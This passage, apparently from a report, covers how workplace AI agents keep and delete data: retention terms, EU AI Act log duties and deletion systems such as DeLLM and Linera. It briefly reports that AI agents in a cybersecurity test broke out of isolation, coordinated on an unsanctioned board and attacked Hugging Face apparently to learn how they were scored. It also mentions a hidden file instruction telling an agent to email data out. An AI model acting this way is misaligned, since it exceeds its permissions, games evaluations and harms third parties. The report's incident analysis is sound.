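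Business customers have more control, but they can easily lose it when they use agents. Anthropic's zero data retention covers ordinary requests to its models but not several features that agents commonly use, such as running code, storing files and connecting to outside tools through Anthropic's servers. Anthropic usually accepts requests that use these features and stores the data under each feature's own rules. An update can also add one of these features to a tool the customer already uses. Versions of Anthropic's web search tool from 9 February 2026 onwards filter results by running code, and Anthropic can keep data from code execution for up to 30 days. A developer who installs the new version has to turn the filtering off to stay within the zero data retention agreement.

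The default periods for business agents can also be much longer than 30 days. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. For agents that run on employees' own computers, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's default is six years for the transcripts available to compliance staff, though the customer can set a shorter period. If the manager in the grievance example had used such an agent on 10 February 2026, the transcript could last until February 2032, six years after the file's deletion date. According to an undated Slack listing, administrators can set the retention period for OpenAI's workplace agents, but the minimum is 90 days, so an employer that wants a 30-day limit has to delete conversations itself.

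Anthropic's documents are also inconsistent about retention, so an employer should rely on its contract. The December documentation describes prompts and answers as "not retained by default" but also calls 30-day retention "standard". Under the June terms, Anthropic deletes API data within 30 days.

### The duty to keep logs under the EU AI Act

The GDPR limits how long organisations keep personal data, but the EU's AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping some logs from "high-risk" AI systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about promotion or dismissal, or AI in products that already need safety approval, such as toys.

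Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep these logs. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

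These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk rules. Their start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act also doesn't cover every workplace agent. A general assistant that summarises one grievance file for a manager is probably not high-risk, because classification depends mainly on the system's intended purpose. An agent intended to evaluate employees' performance or recommend dismissals would normally be high-risk. Under Article 25, an employer that adapts a general assistant for such a use may take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

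Suppose a high-risk agent reads a grievance file on 10 February 2028, and the file is due for deletion at the end of that month. Under the AI Act's six-month minimum, the employer has to keep the agent's logs until at least 10 August, more than five months after deleting the file. If the employee asks for erasure in April, the employer can point to the exception in Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR for processing that EU law requires. However, that exception covers only what is necessary, and the six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

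Much of the conflict between the two provisions, which seem to defer to each other, disappears if the log doesn't contain the file's text. Article 12 requires records of *events*. For most high-risk systems it doesn't require the full text of every prompt and tool result, so an employer that keeps all that text for six months has to show why it needs to. Remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd, are an exception because Article 12(3) requires their logs to include the input data that led to a match.

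An employer may also need to copy logs before its supplier deletes them. OpenAI keeps the compliance logs it offers to large business and education customers for 30 days, and tells customers that want to keep them longer to download them continuously. An employer using ChatGPT for a high-risk purpose could argue that it had no control over logs OpenAI has deleted, but the argument would be weak if the employer could have downloaded them. OpenAI's deletion process doesn't cover downloaded copies. Deleting a chat through the compliance API also doesn't delete OpenAI's internal audit and security logs.

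### Why security teams want longer logs

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one works. Each may look harmless on its own, and a provider that discards every prompt after answering it can't compare them. In June 2026, Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days' retention on its most capable models, even for customers with zero data retention.

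An attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, shows why investigators need the contents of logs. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the site. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, not at stealing the answers. A list of network connections might have shown which agents contacted Hugging Face, but it could hardly have shown why they did so.

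Late discovery is the main argument for keeping logs longer. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. A 30-day log would still have held everything then. But on 30 July, according to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Unless someone had noticed the April events sooner, their entries in a 30-day log would have been deleted by the end of May.

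These logs came from the companies' own tests and probably contained little about ordinary people. Employers' logs contain much more, so employers would need a better reason to keep every session for months. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic changed its approach to retention after business customers complained that they couldn't use its best models with sensitive information. The month before, OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping prompts.

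Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which stores the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts also go to the customer, whose security staff must handle them. Controlling the storage lets an employer include the data in its own retention schedule and erasure process, but the data still exists. Anthropic doesn't run its hosted agents under this arrangement.

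### Whether one log can satisfy both duties

In their survey of always-on agents, Ding and colleagues count audit records as part of an agent's lasting state, alongside its memories. They say such a system should, among other things, extend deletions to derived records and preserve each record's origin. These two requirements conflict if the record of an item's origin includes the item's text. Employers can reduce the conflict in three main ways, each of which loses some evidence.

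An employer can log references instead of content. For the grievance session, the log would record the time, the manager's account, the tool and a random identifier for the file and its version. The log shouldn't include the file name, which may contain the employee's name. When the retention label expires and the employer deletes the file, the employer can still use the log to prove that the agent read that version at 10.14 on 10 February. For most high-risk systems this could satisfy Article 12, provided the employer also records errors, warnings and the agent's actions.

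When a log contains only references to the files an agent read, deleting a file removes the record of what the agent saw in it. Suppose someone had hidden an instruction in a file telling the agent to email it to an outside address. After the file's deletion, the log would show that the agent read a file and then sent an email, but not that the file caused the email. References to web pages are even less reliable, since a page can change an hour after the agent visits it. Adding a *hash*, a short code computed from the contents, lets an investigator confirm that a surviving copy matches what the agent read. The investigator can't recreate a lost file from its hash, but anyone who has the hash of something short and predictable, such as a phone number, can recover the number by hashing every possible one until they find a match.

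Alternatively, an employer can keep the full log and redact it on request. This preserves the most evidence about everyone who doesn't ask for erasure. But the employer has to find the person who does ask in every prompt, tool result, trace and screenshot, including those that don't name her. Redaction also conflicts with the usual protection against tampering. OpenAI describes its compliance logs as immutable and append-only, meaning that the log gains new entries but nobody can edit the old ones. This makes a log more credible in court but impossible to redact. A system can avoid the problem by storing the contents separately and keeping only their hashes in the permanent log. The employer can then delete the contents without breaking the log, but only the hashes of the deleted contents remain.

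An employer also can't prove from a redacted log what the missing words were, and an opponent in a lawsuit may suspect that they were damaging. The employer should therefore check for a legal hold before redacting anything, and record who made each redaction, when and why. Automated redaction can also remove too much. In the newspapers' case against OpenAI, it initially made 20 million chats almost unusable as evidence.

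Separate retention periods are the most practical compromise. The employer could keep references and actions for six months and delete the contents (prompts, tool results and screenshots) after 30 days. An alert or a legal hold would stop deletion for the affected sessions. Under this policy, investigators of the Hugging Face attack would have had about three weeks from 20 July to freeze the contents before the earliest expired. Only the references and actions would have remained from the events in April. An employer that tends to discover incidents late can keep contents longer, but the GDPR requires it to justify the longer period, and its past incidents are the best evidence for doing so.

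This arrangement works only if the logs include the agent's actions. OpenAI's compliance logs for the withdrawn ChatGPT agent contained the conversations but not the individual actions, such as what the agent did in its browser or requested from connected apps. An employer that kept those logs for six years would still have had no record of which pages the agent opened. Before setting retention periods, an employer should run a test session in which the agent reads a file and sends a message, then check that both events appear in the log.

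## Tracking which messages were derived from a deleted one

A log of which items an agent read before each reply can also help with deletion, because it shows what the agent may have written from a given source. A *lineage graph* stores this record as arrows that software can follow from each item to every item the model wrote after reading it. Three systems proposed in 2026 rely on such a record. DeLLM deletes everything the arrows lead to from the source, MemoRepair also tries to replace what it withdraws, and a third system reruns the agent without the source.

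### What counts as derived

DeLLM is the work of Ohrimenko, whose tests on ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini appeared in the section on assistants and memory systems. Her definition starts from the *context* of a reply, which is everything the model received before writing it. A message *taints* a reply if it was in the reply's context. It also taints the reply indirectly, through a chain of earlier replies, if it was in the context of the first and each was in the context of the next. The *dependence set* of a message m contains m and every reply that m taints:

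Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ that had m in its context

A correct deletion removes the whole set and leaves everything else.

This rule applies whether or not the model used the message. If a grievance was in the context when an agent answered a question about the canteen menu, the answer counts as derived from the grievance. The rule is this broad because software can observe what enters a context but can't reliably observe what the model used. Ameur and colleagues prove that, under this rule, if the sources are independent of each other, nothing outside the dependence set can reveal anything about the deleted source. They also consider a narrower rule that counts only the three context items most similar to the new text. It deletes less but gives no such guarantee, because the model may have copied a detail from another item.

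In Ohrimenko's main example, a user opens a conversation with "I live in Paris". The model's replies are the even-numbered messages. Reply 2 confirms the city, and replies 4 and 8 contain clues to the city that would remain after deleting messages 1 and 2, as in the Gemini test. The table applies the definition to three ways of choosing each context.

| Reply | Context: full history | Context: last five messages | Context: selected messages |
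|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 6 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 to 7 | 3 to 7 | 1 and 7 |
| **Dependence set of message 1** | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |

The paper is inconsistent about reply 6. One example lists it among the replies that had message 1 in their context, but another omits it from the dependence set for both the full history and the five-message window. By the definition, reply 6 belongs in the set in both cases. Omitting it is correct only for the selected contexts.

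The middle column extends the earlier example of a five-message window, in which the location reached reply 8 through reply 4. Reply 10 has replies 6 and 8 in its context, and the chain from message 1 continues as long as each context includes the previous reply. In a conversation of 1,000 messages, deleting the first one would mean deleting all 500 replies. A running summary included in every context has the same effect.

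### How DeLLM limits what it deletes

DeLLM is a program that sits between the user and a model with no memory of its own. For each new message, it gives the model up to five of the most similar earlier messages from the stored conversation, ignoring any with a cosine similarity of 0.25 or less. Unlike most chat software, it doesn't automatically include the latest exchange. It then saves the reply and adds an arrow from each message in the context to the reply. When the user asks for a deletion, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows the arrows and removes everything it reaches.

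Ohrimenko tested this with two small OpenAI models and two sets of invented facts. Persona Facts has 100 people with ten statements each, and the user asks the system to delete one statement per person. She also took 40 facts to delete and 400 to keep from TOFU, a set of facts about fictional authors. The table shows the percentage of questions about the deleted facts that each system answered correctly before and after the deletion request. A language model graded the answers.

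| Facts and model | No memory | Full history in context | DeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Facts, gpt-4.1-nano | 1 | 100, then 96 | 100, then 2.5 |
| Persona Facts, gpt-5-nano | 1.7 | 100, then 98.5 | 100, then 2.5 |
| TOFU, gpt-4.1-nano | 32.5 | 75, then 70 | 95, then 27.5 |
| TOFU, gpt-5-nano | 35 | 89, then 95 | 92.5, then 37.5 |

The "no memory" column shows how often the model could guess the answer. After deletion, DeLLM scored at most 2.5 percentage points above that rate (the paper's text gives 1.5, but its table lists 37.5 against 35). Asking a model with the full history to forget made little difference, and in one case it raised the score, possibly because the request repeated the fact.

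DeLLM kept answering questions about the other facts as well as before, or better, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't delete too much. Those facts were in the user's own messages, and the lineage graph never marks a user's message as derived from another, so following the graph could not have removed them. Over-deletion would remove replies, such as a travel plan that happened to have a deleted message in its context, and the experiments don't count how many replies DeLLM removed.

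Choosing a few messages for each context can also reduce accuracy. On 100 long conversations between people, DeLLM answered 79 and 69 per cent of questions correctly with the two models, compared with 84 and 76 per cent when the models received the whole conversation. But the smaller contexts helped on the longer TOFU material.

An alternative is to delete every message that resembles the request, without using a graph. Ohrimenko tried this on 20 of the invented people. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required a similarity threshold so low that accuracy on the facts to keep fell from 100 to 25.8 per cent. A higher threshold kept that accuracy at 86 per cent, but the model still answered 9 per cent of the questions about deleted facts. The two systems also differed in how much history they gave the model, since the alternative provided all of it while DeLLM provided a selection. Running DeLLM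 with the graph switched off would have shown how much the graph contributes.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) ran a separate test of deletion by lineage in *AfterDeleteBench*. They gave an agent secret codes, copied its messages into a summary and deleted the original message. When they asked for the code directly, the model gave it in about two-thirds of cases, while agents that had never received the code never produced it. Removing every summary that drew on the deleted message and rebuilding it from the other messages cut recovery to zero. This was a best case, because the summaries were just the messages joined together and the lineage was complete, so real products may do worse. In a second experiment, the memory held the parts of each code in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models reconstructed 62 to 99 per cent of the codes, although a search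 for leftover copies of the complete code would have found nothing to delete.

Lineage tracking can't find related facts that the user revealed separately. It wouldn't link "I usually run next to the Seine" to "I live in Paris", because the user wrote both and neither was derived from the other. Ameur and colleagues' proof assumes that sources are independent, and these two messages are not. *MemCut* (2026) measures the problem with 456 hand-written secrets, each with a trail of related evidence in the conversation. After a language model chose ten further messages to delete, a model given the surviving evidence could still recover 39 to 76 per cent of the secrets. DeLLM could catch some of these messages by matching the request more loosely, but it would then delete unrelated ones too. Ohrimenko suggests showing users everything the system intends to remove, with the reason for each item,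 and asking them to confirm.

### Replacing what the agent loses

Deleting a whole dependence set can discard unrelated information. In the grievance example, the summary of the manager's week and the profile based on it both derive from one sentence about the dispute, but most of the summary was probably about other things. The summary can instead be rewritten from the remaining sources. This is called *re-derivation*, and Ohrimenko recommends it for summaries.

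Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, work out the procedure in detail:

1. **Withdraw.** The system stops the agent from using the deleted source and everything derived from it, before any repair begins.
2. **Repair.** It tries to write new versions from material that the deletion didn't affect. The profile has to wait until the summary is ready.
3. **Validate.** It checks the new versions, for example by running a stored procedure in an isolated environment.
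4. **Republish.** It returns a new version to the agent's memory only if that version and all the repaired items it depends on have passed.

Repairs take computation, so the system also selects which ones are worthwhile. It gives each candidate a value w and an amount of computation c, and picks the group with the highest total of w − λc, where λ sets how heavily computation counts. It can pick an item only if it also picks the repaired items it depends on. Suppose λ is 0.3, the summary has value 1 and computation 4, and the profile has value 2 and computation 1. The summary scores −0.2, so it isn't worth repairing on its own. But the profile scores 1.7 and depends on the summary, so the system repairs both for a total of 1.5. A standard graph algorithm finds the best group exactly.

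Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems, including mem0, on records of agents using software tools (ToolBench) and on tasks that span several sessions (MemoryArena). After a source became invalid, the existing systems left 69.8 to 94.3 per cent of the affected items available to the agent. MemoRepair left none by design, because it withdraws every item that a complete lineage graph traces to the source. Removing all of those items without repairing any also leaves none.

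The experiments mainly test repairs, and little could be repaired after deletions. MemoRepair restored 22.4 per cent of the repair candidates on ToolBench and only 5.1 per cent on MemoryArena, where many items could not exist without the deleted source. Attempting every possible repair would have restored 24.6 and 5.5 per cent, using about 1.6 times the resources. On the paper's score for the effect on later tasks, repairing was better than removing everything by 0.36 points out of 100 on ToolBench and 0.21 on MemoryArena. An employer deleting expired files could reasonably remove everything derived from them and rewrite only the few summaries that staff still need.

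It would take less work to keep any summary that still has at least one valid source. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts references so that it can keep such shared items, although the paper's formal definition requires removing every dependent item. A system that kept the manager's weekly summary because it has other sources would also keep the sentence about the dispute, unless it rewrote the summary.

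### Running the agent again without the source

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter goal than removing the derived items, which is that after a deletion the agent should behave as if it had never received the source. The system keeps a record of the agent's inputs and saves checkpoints. If a session has T steps and the source arrived at step τ, everything before τ is already correct, so the system restores the checkpoint from just before τ, removes the source from the recorded inputs and reruns the remaining T − τ + 1 steps. If the source arrived at step 15 of a 20-step session, the system reruns six steps instead of 20. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can guarantee fewer steps unless it can tell which parts of the agent's later state the source influenced.

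In tests on 280 scripted sessions, deleting only the saved memory had no effect. The agent still revealed the information or acted on it in 86 to 100 per cent of sessions, because its answers, plans and summaries still contained it. It never did so after a replay. Cutting the source out of the model's cached input still left 93 per cent of sessions leaking in one set of tests, because the model had computed the surrounding cache entries while reading the source and they carried traces of it.

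A second experiment tested for influence that a text search would miss. Users told the agent to avoid one of two similar companies and later withdrew the preference. After the memory was gone, the agent never mentioned the preference but still avoided that company every time. After a replay, it avoided the company in 32 per cent of cases, the same rate as an agent that had never received the preference. An employer could have the same problem after deleting a grievance if an agent had stopped recommending an employee for projects without recording why.

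Replaying required the model to reprocess an average of 133 tokens (word fragments), compared with 1,235 for restarting the session, which is the ninefold reduction reported in the paper's abstract. Most of that reduction came from ordinary prompt caching, which by itself cut a restart to 202 tokens. The rest came from knowing which later steps did not depend on the source, which was half of them in these tests. When every later step depends on the source, replay reprocesses as many tokens as a restart with caching.

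The guarantee also requires that the model give the same output for the same input, that the later inputs be the ones the agent would have received anyway, and that the agent not have done anything a replay can't undo, such as sending an email. User replies can break the second condition. If the agent recommended the Louvre and the user replied "I went there yesterday", the recorded reply no longer fits the new conversation and still hints at Paris.

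Replay therefore works well for a password that someone pasted by accident, or a malicious instruction that a detector finds minutes after the agent read it, but it works poorly for retention schedules. If an agent reads a file two years before its deletion date, the employer would have to keep every input from those two years and rerun all the work. An employer that deletes the contents of its logs after 30 days could not replay anything older.

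### What all three systems assume

All three need someone to have recorded lineage from the start. Ohrimenko couldn't use the graph on the conversations between people because they came without any record of which message led to which. When Zhao and colleagues removed just 1 per cent of the arrows from their graph, 17.7 per cent of the affected items stayed available after a deletion, and removing 5 per cent left 61.8 per cent. One missing arrow near the source can hide everything beyond it. An employer that has only dates can use a cruder rule, justified by Yao and colleagues, that only what the agent produced before it read the source is certain to be clean. The employer would then have to delete or re-derive everything the agent wrote afterwards.

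The systems also depend on every write passing through them. If an agent saves a summary in a shared folder with an ordinary file tool, the graph inside the memory program won't link to it unless the developer has connected that tool too. The graph can't link to a copy that a manager pasted into an email. A memory program can also make unexpected copies itself, as mem0's history database shows.

Finally, the operator's storage has to carry out the system's deletions. Ohrimenko's definition allows DeLLM to mark messages as removed but keep them, provided they never enter another context. MemoRepair's withdrawal stops the agent from using an item but leaves it on disk, and a replay keeps the recording of the original session. Ameur and colleagues object that such methods depend on the storage being trustworthy after the deletion. If the database only soft-deletes, or the previous night's backup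 still exists, someone who later obtains the files can read the source and everything the agent derived from it.

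## Destroying the keys to everything derived from a source

A lineage graph shows an employer which artifacts to delete, but someone still has to remove each one from databases, old files and back-ups. *Cryptographic erasure* avoids most of that work. The system encrypts data before storing it and later deletes it by destroying the key. The encrypted text, or *ciphertext*, can stay where it is because nobody can read it. In November 2026, Ameur and colleagues proposed Linera, which extends this method from a single item to everything an agent has written from it.

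### Why a key is easier to destroy than a file

Overwriting a file doesn't reliably remove it. According to NIST's 2025 draft guidelines, flash drives have spare cells that users can't reach, and cryptographic erasure may be the only workable option for cloud storage, where customers can't access the physical disks. Ratliff, Goh and colleagues add in *HOLEPUNCH* that storage hardware silently duplicates blocks of data. A key is only about 32 bytes long, so an employer is more likely to know where every copy of it is.

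NIST currently defines cryptographic erasure as a "purge" technique, meaning one that should prevent even a well-equipped laboratory from recovering the data. Under the draft, the system must have encrypted the data before first storing it, and the organisation must destroy every copy of the key, including any in back-ups. If software keeps its keys in ordinary files, the draft recommends adding a second method of deletion unless the organisation is confident that it can destroy them all.

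### One key per object or per epoch

The simplest scheme gives each object its own key. Holepunch, described in an abstract posted by IACR (2023), encrypts everything it writes to disk and, when someone deletes a file, makes that file's key impossible to compute again. A memory program could do the same for each message, summary and embedding.

*Ghost Vectors* proposes using one key per *epoch*, the period between a user's deletion requests. When a request arrives, the system encrypts the user's embeddings with the current key, discards that key and creates a new one for later entries. Chakraborttii and colleagues tested this on 500 deleted embeddings, and Vec2Text recovered nothing. Encryption took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 8 milliseconds for separate keys.

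By this description, the embeddings are stored on disk unencrypted until someone requests their deletion. That violates NIST's first condition, because an old disk block or backup may still contain the original numbers. Chakraborttii and colleagues also found that a deleted key can survive in SQLite's unused space, so they recommend keeping keys in separate hardware.

Their system also produces a signed record of each key change, which they describe as cryptographic proof of erasure. The record contains a hash of the user's identifier, the old and new epoch numbers and the time. It is good evidence that the operator logged a key change, but an operator who kept a copy of the old key could sign the same record.

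Neither scheme deals with what the model wrote. If a manager's message about a grievance and the agent's summary of it have separate keys, destroying the message's key leaves the summary readable. With epoch keys, the system has to re-encrypt the records the user wants to keep before it destroys the old key, as in the version Ameur and colleagues built for comparison. The summary is one of those records, so it gets a new key and stays readable.

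### How Linera computes its keys

Linera makes the key of each derived artifact depend on the keys of its *parents*, the items it came from. Suppose the manager sends the agent two messages on 10 February, one about the dispute and one about the holiday rota. On 13 February the agent writes a summary with both messages in its context. In March it uses the summary to write a profile entry, and writes a reminder from the rota message alone.

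Each item has a random public tag, t, and the system holds one secret, S. A function F turns S and a tag into a key that looks random, and a second function H (the standard HKDF) combines several keys into one.

| Item | Parents | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute message | None | k₁ = F(S, t₁) |
| Rota message | None | k₂ = F(S, t₂) |
| Summary | Both messages | k₃ = H(k₁, k₂, F(S, t₃)) |
| Profile entry | Summary | k₄ = H(k₃, F(S, t₄)) |
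| Reminder | Rota message | k₅ = H(k₂, F(S, t₅)) |

To delete the dispute message, Linera changes S so that F no longer works for t₁. Nobody can then compute k₁. The summary's key depends on k₁, and the profile entry's key depends on the summary's key, so the summary and profile entry become unreadable too. The rota message and the reminder stay readable. Each derived artifact's key also includes a term for its own tag, so the manager can delete a mistaken profile entry without losing the summary it was derived from.

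Disabling one tag without affecting the others is called *puncturing*. Linera does it with a tree of random-looking numbers called seeds. A hash function produces two seeds from the root seed, two more from each of those, and so on until there is one for every possible tag. Three-digit binary tags would need eight. To puncture tag 101, the system discards the root and keeps the seeds for the branches 0, 11 and 100. These three can regenerate the seeds for the other seven tags but not the one for 101, because a hash function can't be run backwards. Linera uses 32-digit tags, so each deletion adds at most 32 seeds of 40 bytes. After 100 deletions, S took up about 95 kilobytes.

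Linera encrypts embeddings in groups, and each group's key depends on the keys of all its members. Before puncturing, the system decrypts any group that contains a deleted item. Afterwards it rebuilds the group without that item under a new key, so old copies of the group become unreadable as well.

Ameur and colleagues prove the scheme secure with a guessing game. An attacker chooses two texts of equal length, and the system picks one at random and stores it, for example as the summary of a message. The attacker sees every ciphertext the system writes. After the system deletes the message, the attacker also receives the current S and has to guess which text the system stored. The proof shows that no practical attacker can guess noticeably better than chance, provided the standard encryption methods Linera uses are sound.

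### Back-ups and old copies of the secret

This helps with back-ups. In the earlier example, the employer that restored a server from an old back-up needed a list of past erasure requests so it could reapply them. With Linera, the deleted memories would be restored only as unreadable ciphertext.

The guarantee fails if the attacker obtains a copy of S from before the deletion. Linera saves each new version of S as a file and renames it to replace the old one. This prevents a crash from corrupting S, but the old version may remain on the disk for the same reasons that overwriting is unreliable. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping S in dedicated security hardware or in a file sealed by the computer's security chip. The employer must also keep S out of its ordinary back-ups, since last night's copy would make everything deleted today readable again. But if it keeps no spare copy, one hardware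 failure destroys the agent's whole memory. To guard against that, it would need a second secure device that also applies every deletion.

To stop S from growing, Linera can occasionally re-encrypt all surviving items under a new secret. Re-encrypting a million items took about a minute. Once the old secret is gone, earlier back-ups can't restore even the memories the employer wants to keep, so it should make a new back-up immediately.

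An outsider can't verify that nobody copied S before it was destroyed, so Ameur and colleagues' claim that an operator can show that no key to the deleted data exists "anywhere" is too strong. Secure hardware that never releases S would make the claim much more credible.

### Which items count as parents

The encryption depends on an accurate list of each artifact's parents. Ameur and colleagues compile this list using the two rules described in the previous section. The *sound rule* counts everything in the model's context as a parent, as DeLLM's test for tainted replies does. The *attributed rule* counts only the three context items whose embeddings are closest to the artifact's.

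The sound rule can be proved sufficient by going through the artifacts in the order the model wrote them. If the first artifact did not have the deleted message in its context, the message can't have influenced it. Each later artifact outside the deleted message's lineage had only unaffected items in its context, so it is unaffected too. This proof doesn't hold under the attributed rule.

### How many secrets leaked

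In their largest test, Ameur and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, write memories of ten long conversations from LoCoMo, a public test set. The conversations had 5,953 turns (single messages) in 272 sessions. The researchers planted 71 canaries, such as a door code paired with the invented name of a building manager, and later deleted the turns that contained them. They then gave an attacker every file and the current keys.

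The attacker could succeed in four ways: finding the exact secret in readable text, finding it in the raw files, picking the true sentence out of 100 candidates by comparing embeddings, or finding an artifact that still mentioned the canary's topic. The table also includes an earlier run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 35 canaries, which the paper describes in more detail.

| Deletion method | Canaries leaked, 7B model (of 71) | Canaries leaked, 1.5B model (of 35) | Exact secret in readable text, 1.5B | Exact secret in raw files, 1.5B | Items erased, 1.5B |
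|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion, embeddings soft-deleted | 70 | 35 | 14 | 35 | 35 |
| One key per object | 67 | 22 | 14 | 0 | 35 |
| One key per epoch | 67 | 22 | 14 | 0 | 35 |
| Linera, attributed rule | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Linera, sound rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 526 |

In the smaller run, destroying object or epoch keys made the secrets in the raw files unreadable, but all 60 secrets that the 7B model had copied word for word into its memories stayed readable under both schemes. This is the most useful result for an employer because it shows that encrypting every record separately and destroying the right key can still leave most of the deleted information readable.

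The 13 leaks under the attributed rule were less serious because the attacker learned only the topic, for example that the user had mentioned a door code, and not the code itself. If the user had mentioned a grievance, though, the topic may be the sensitive part.

The sound rule's score of zero was almost guaranteed, because each canary was in only one turn and Linera makes everything written with that turn in context unreadable. The test therefore mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, which is to give each object its own key and use a lineage graph to destroy the keys of every descendant of a deleted object. That should also have scored zero. Linera's advantage is that one small change to S deletes everything at once, whereas the alternative might have to destroy thousands of keys and could crash halfway through. Both depend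 equally on a complete record of parents.

### What else a deletion erases

Under the sound rule, deleting 35 turns in the smaller run erased 526 items, most of which had probably never contained a secret. The size of this loss depends on how many turns lie behind each memory, directly or through earlier summaries. Call that number f. The memory survives only if none of its f turns is deleted. If users delete a random share p of all turns, each turn survives with probability 1 − p, so the memory survives with probability

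(1 − p)^f

If p is 1 per cent, a memory written from four turns has a 96 per cent chance of surviving, while one written from 300 turns has a 5 per cent chance.

The 7B model originally summarised whole sessions with the three most similar earlier memories in its context, and those memories had been produced the same way. Each memory therefore derived, directly or indirectly, from an average of 181.5 turns, and deleting 1 per cent of turns erased 73.0 per cent of the memories. When the model instead extracted facts from windows of four turns, without seeing any earlier memories, the average fell to 3.8 turns and the loss to 3.8 per cent.

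Putting the average of 181.5 into the formula gives a predicted loss of about 84 per cent, but the paper's prediction is 77.2 per cent. Ameur and colleagues apply the formula to each memory and then average the results, which is correct because f varies widely. For example, two memories with 63 and 300 turns behind them also average 181.5, but their chances of surviving are 53 and 5 per cent, so the expected loss is 71 per cent.

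The measured loss of 73.0 per cent is an average of three random selections of turns. Single selections can differ a lot because memories that share an early turn disappear together. In the selection the researchers used to test its answers, the agent lost 63 per cent of its memories, keeping 831 of 2,229.

Retention schedules delete the oldest turns first, and in a chain of summaries those turns tend to have the most descendants. An employer that deletes messages after three years could therefore lose nearly everything its agent has written since then, every time a batch expires. Four-turn windows suit a schedule much better, because the turns in a window usually date from the same day and the memory derived from them would expire when they do.

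The loss also grows with the length of the history. On LongMemEval's shorter chat histories, session summaries drew on an average of 11.1 turns, and deleting 1 per cent of turns erased 10.4 per cent of memories. An agent that has worked for the same manager for years would probably lose more of its memories than the one in the LoCoMo test. Ohrimenko gives a similar warning about DeLLM and recommends including summaries in the model's context only selectively.

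### Answers before and after re-derivation

Ameur and colleagues measured how much these losses matter by asking the agent questions about the LoCoMo conversations. They counted only questions whose evidence had survived, since the agent shouldn't be able to answer the others. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one.

| Memories in the store | Session summaries | Four-turn windows |
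|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| 1% of turns deleted | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| 1% deleted, then re-derivation | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| 10% of turns deleted | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| 10% deleted, then re-derivation | 27.3 | 31.9 |

Re-derivation restored the scores almost completely in both cases, but it took much more work with session summaries. After a deletion of 1 per cent, the model had to rewrite the summaries of 169 of the 272 sessions, which took 19 minutes on a powerful graphics card. With windows, it rewrote 57 short passages. An employer could answer an erasure request immediately and rewrite the lost summaries overnight, because the deleted information becomes unreadable as soon as S changes.

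Re-derivation requires the surviving messages, however, so an employer that discards the contents of its logs after 30 days and keeps no other copy can't rebuild an older summary. If it keeps the messages, letting the agent search them directly also reduces the loss. In the smaller run, after a 1 per cent deletion, searches limited to memories found the right session for 18.9 per cent of questions, down from 63.2 per cent. When searches could also return the original messages, the figure fell only from 79.5 to 70.2 per cent.

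The test favours four-turn windows, which look better on every measure in the table. Many LoCoMo questions are about particular facts from the conversation, which a short passage can preserve. A model that never sees its earlier memories can't correct an outdated fact or detect a pattern over several months, and some employers want an agent's memory for those purposes. Short windows also make complete lineage more important, because the model copied more secrets word for word with them (68 of 71, compared with 60).

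### Linera inside mem0

Ameur and colleagues connected Linera to mem0 with about 140 lines of code. The code stores each incoming message as a source and records every memory that mem0 retrieves while processing it. mem0 also gives the model the last ten messages each time, so the code records those too. It then lists all of these as parents of everything mem0 writes.

They repeated the test in which unmodified mem0 had left three secrets in its files. This time the attacker found none, but only one of the agent's 11 memories survived. In a longer test with 60 messages, three of 130 memories survived. The losses were largely due to the ten-message window, which made each deleted message a parent of nearly everything mem0 wrote soon afterwards. An employer using mem0's default settings would therefore nearly wipe the agent's memory with each deletion request, and would have to re-derive most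 of it or make the window smaller.

A deletion this broad could also destroy evidence. If a summary draws on one message that an employee wants erased and another under a legal hold, deleting the first makes the summary permanently unreadable. The employer should check every descendant for holds before it changes S.

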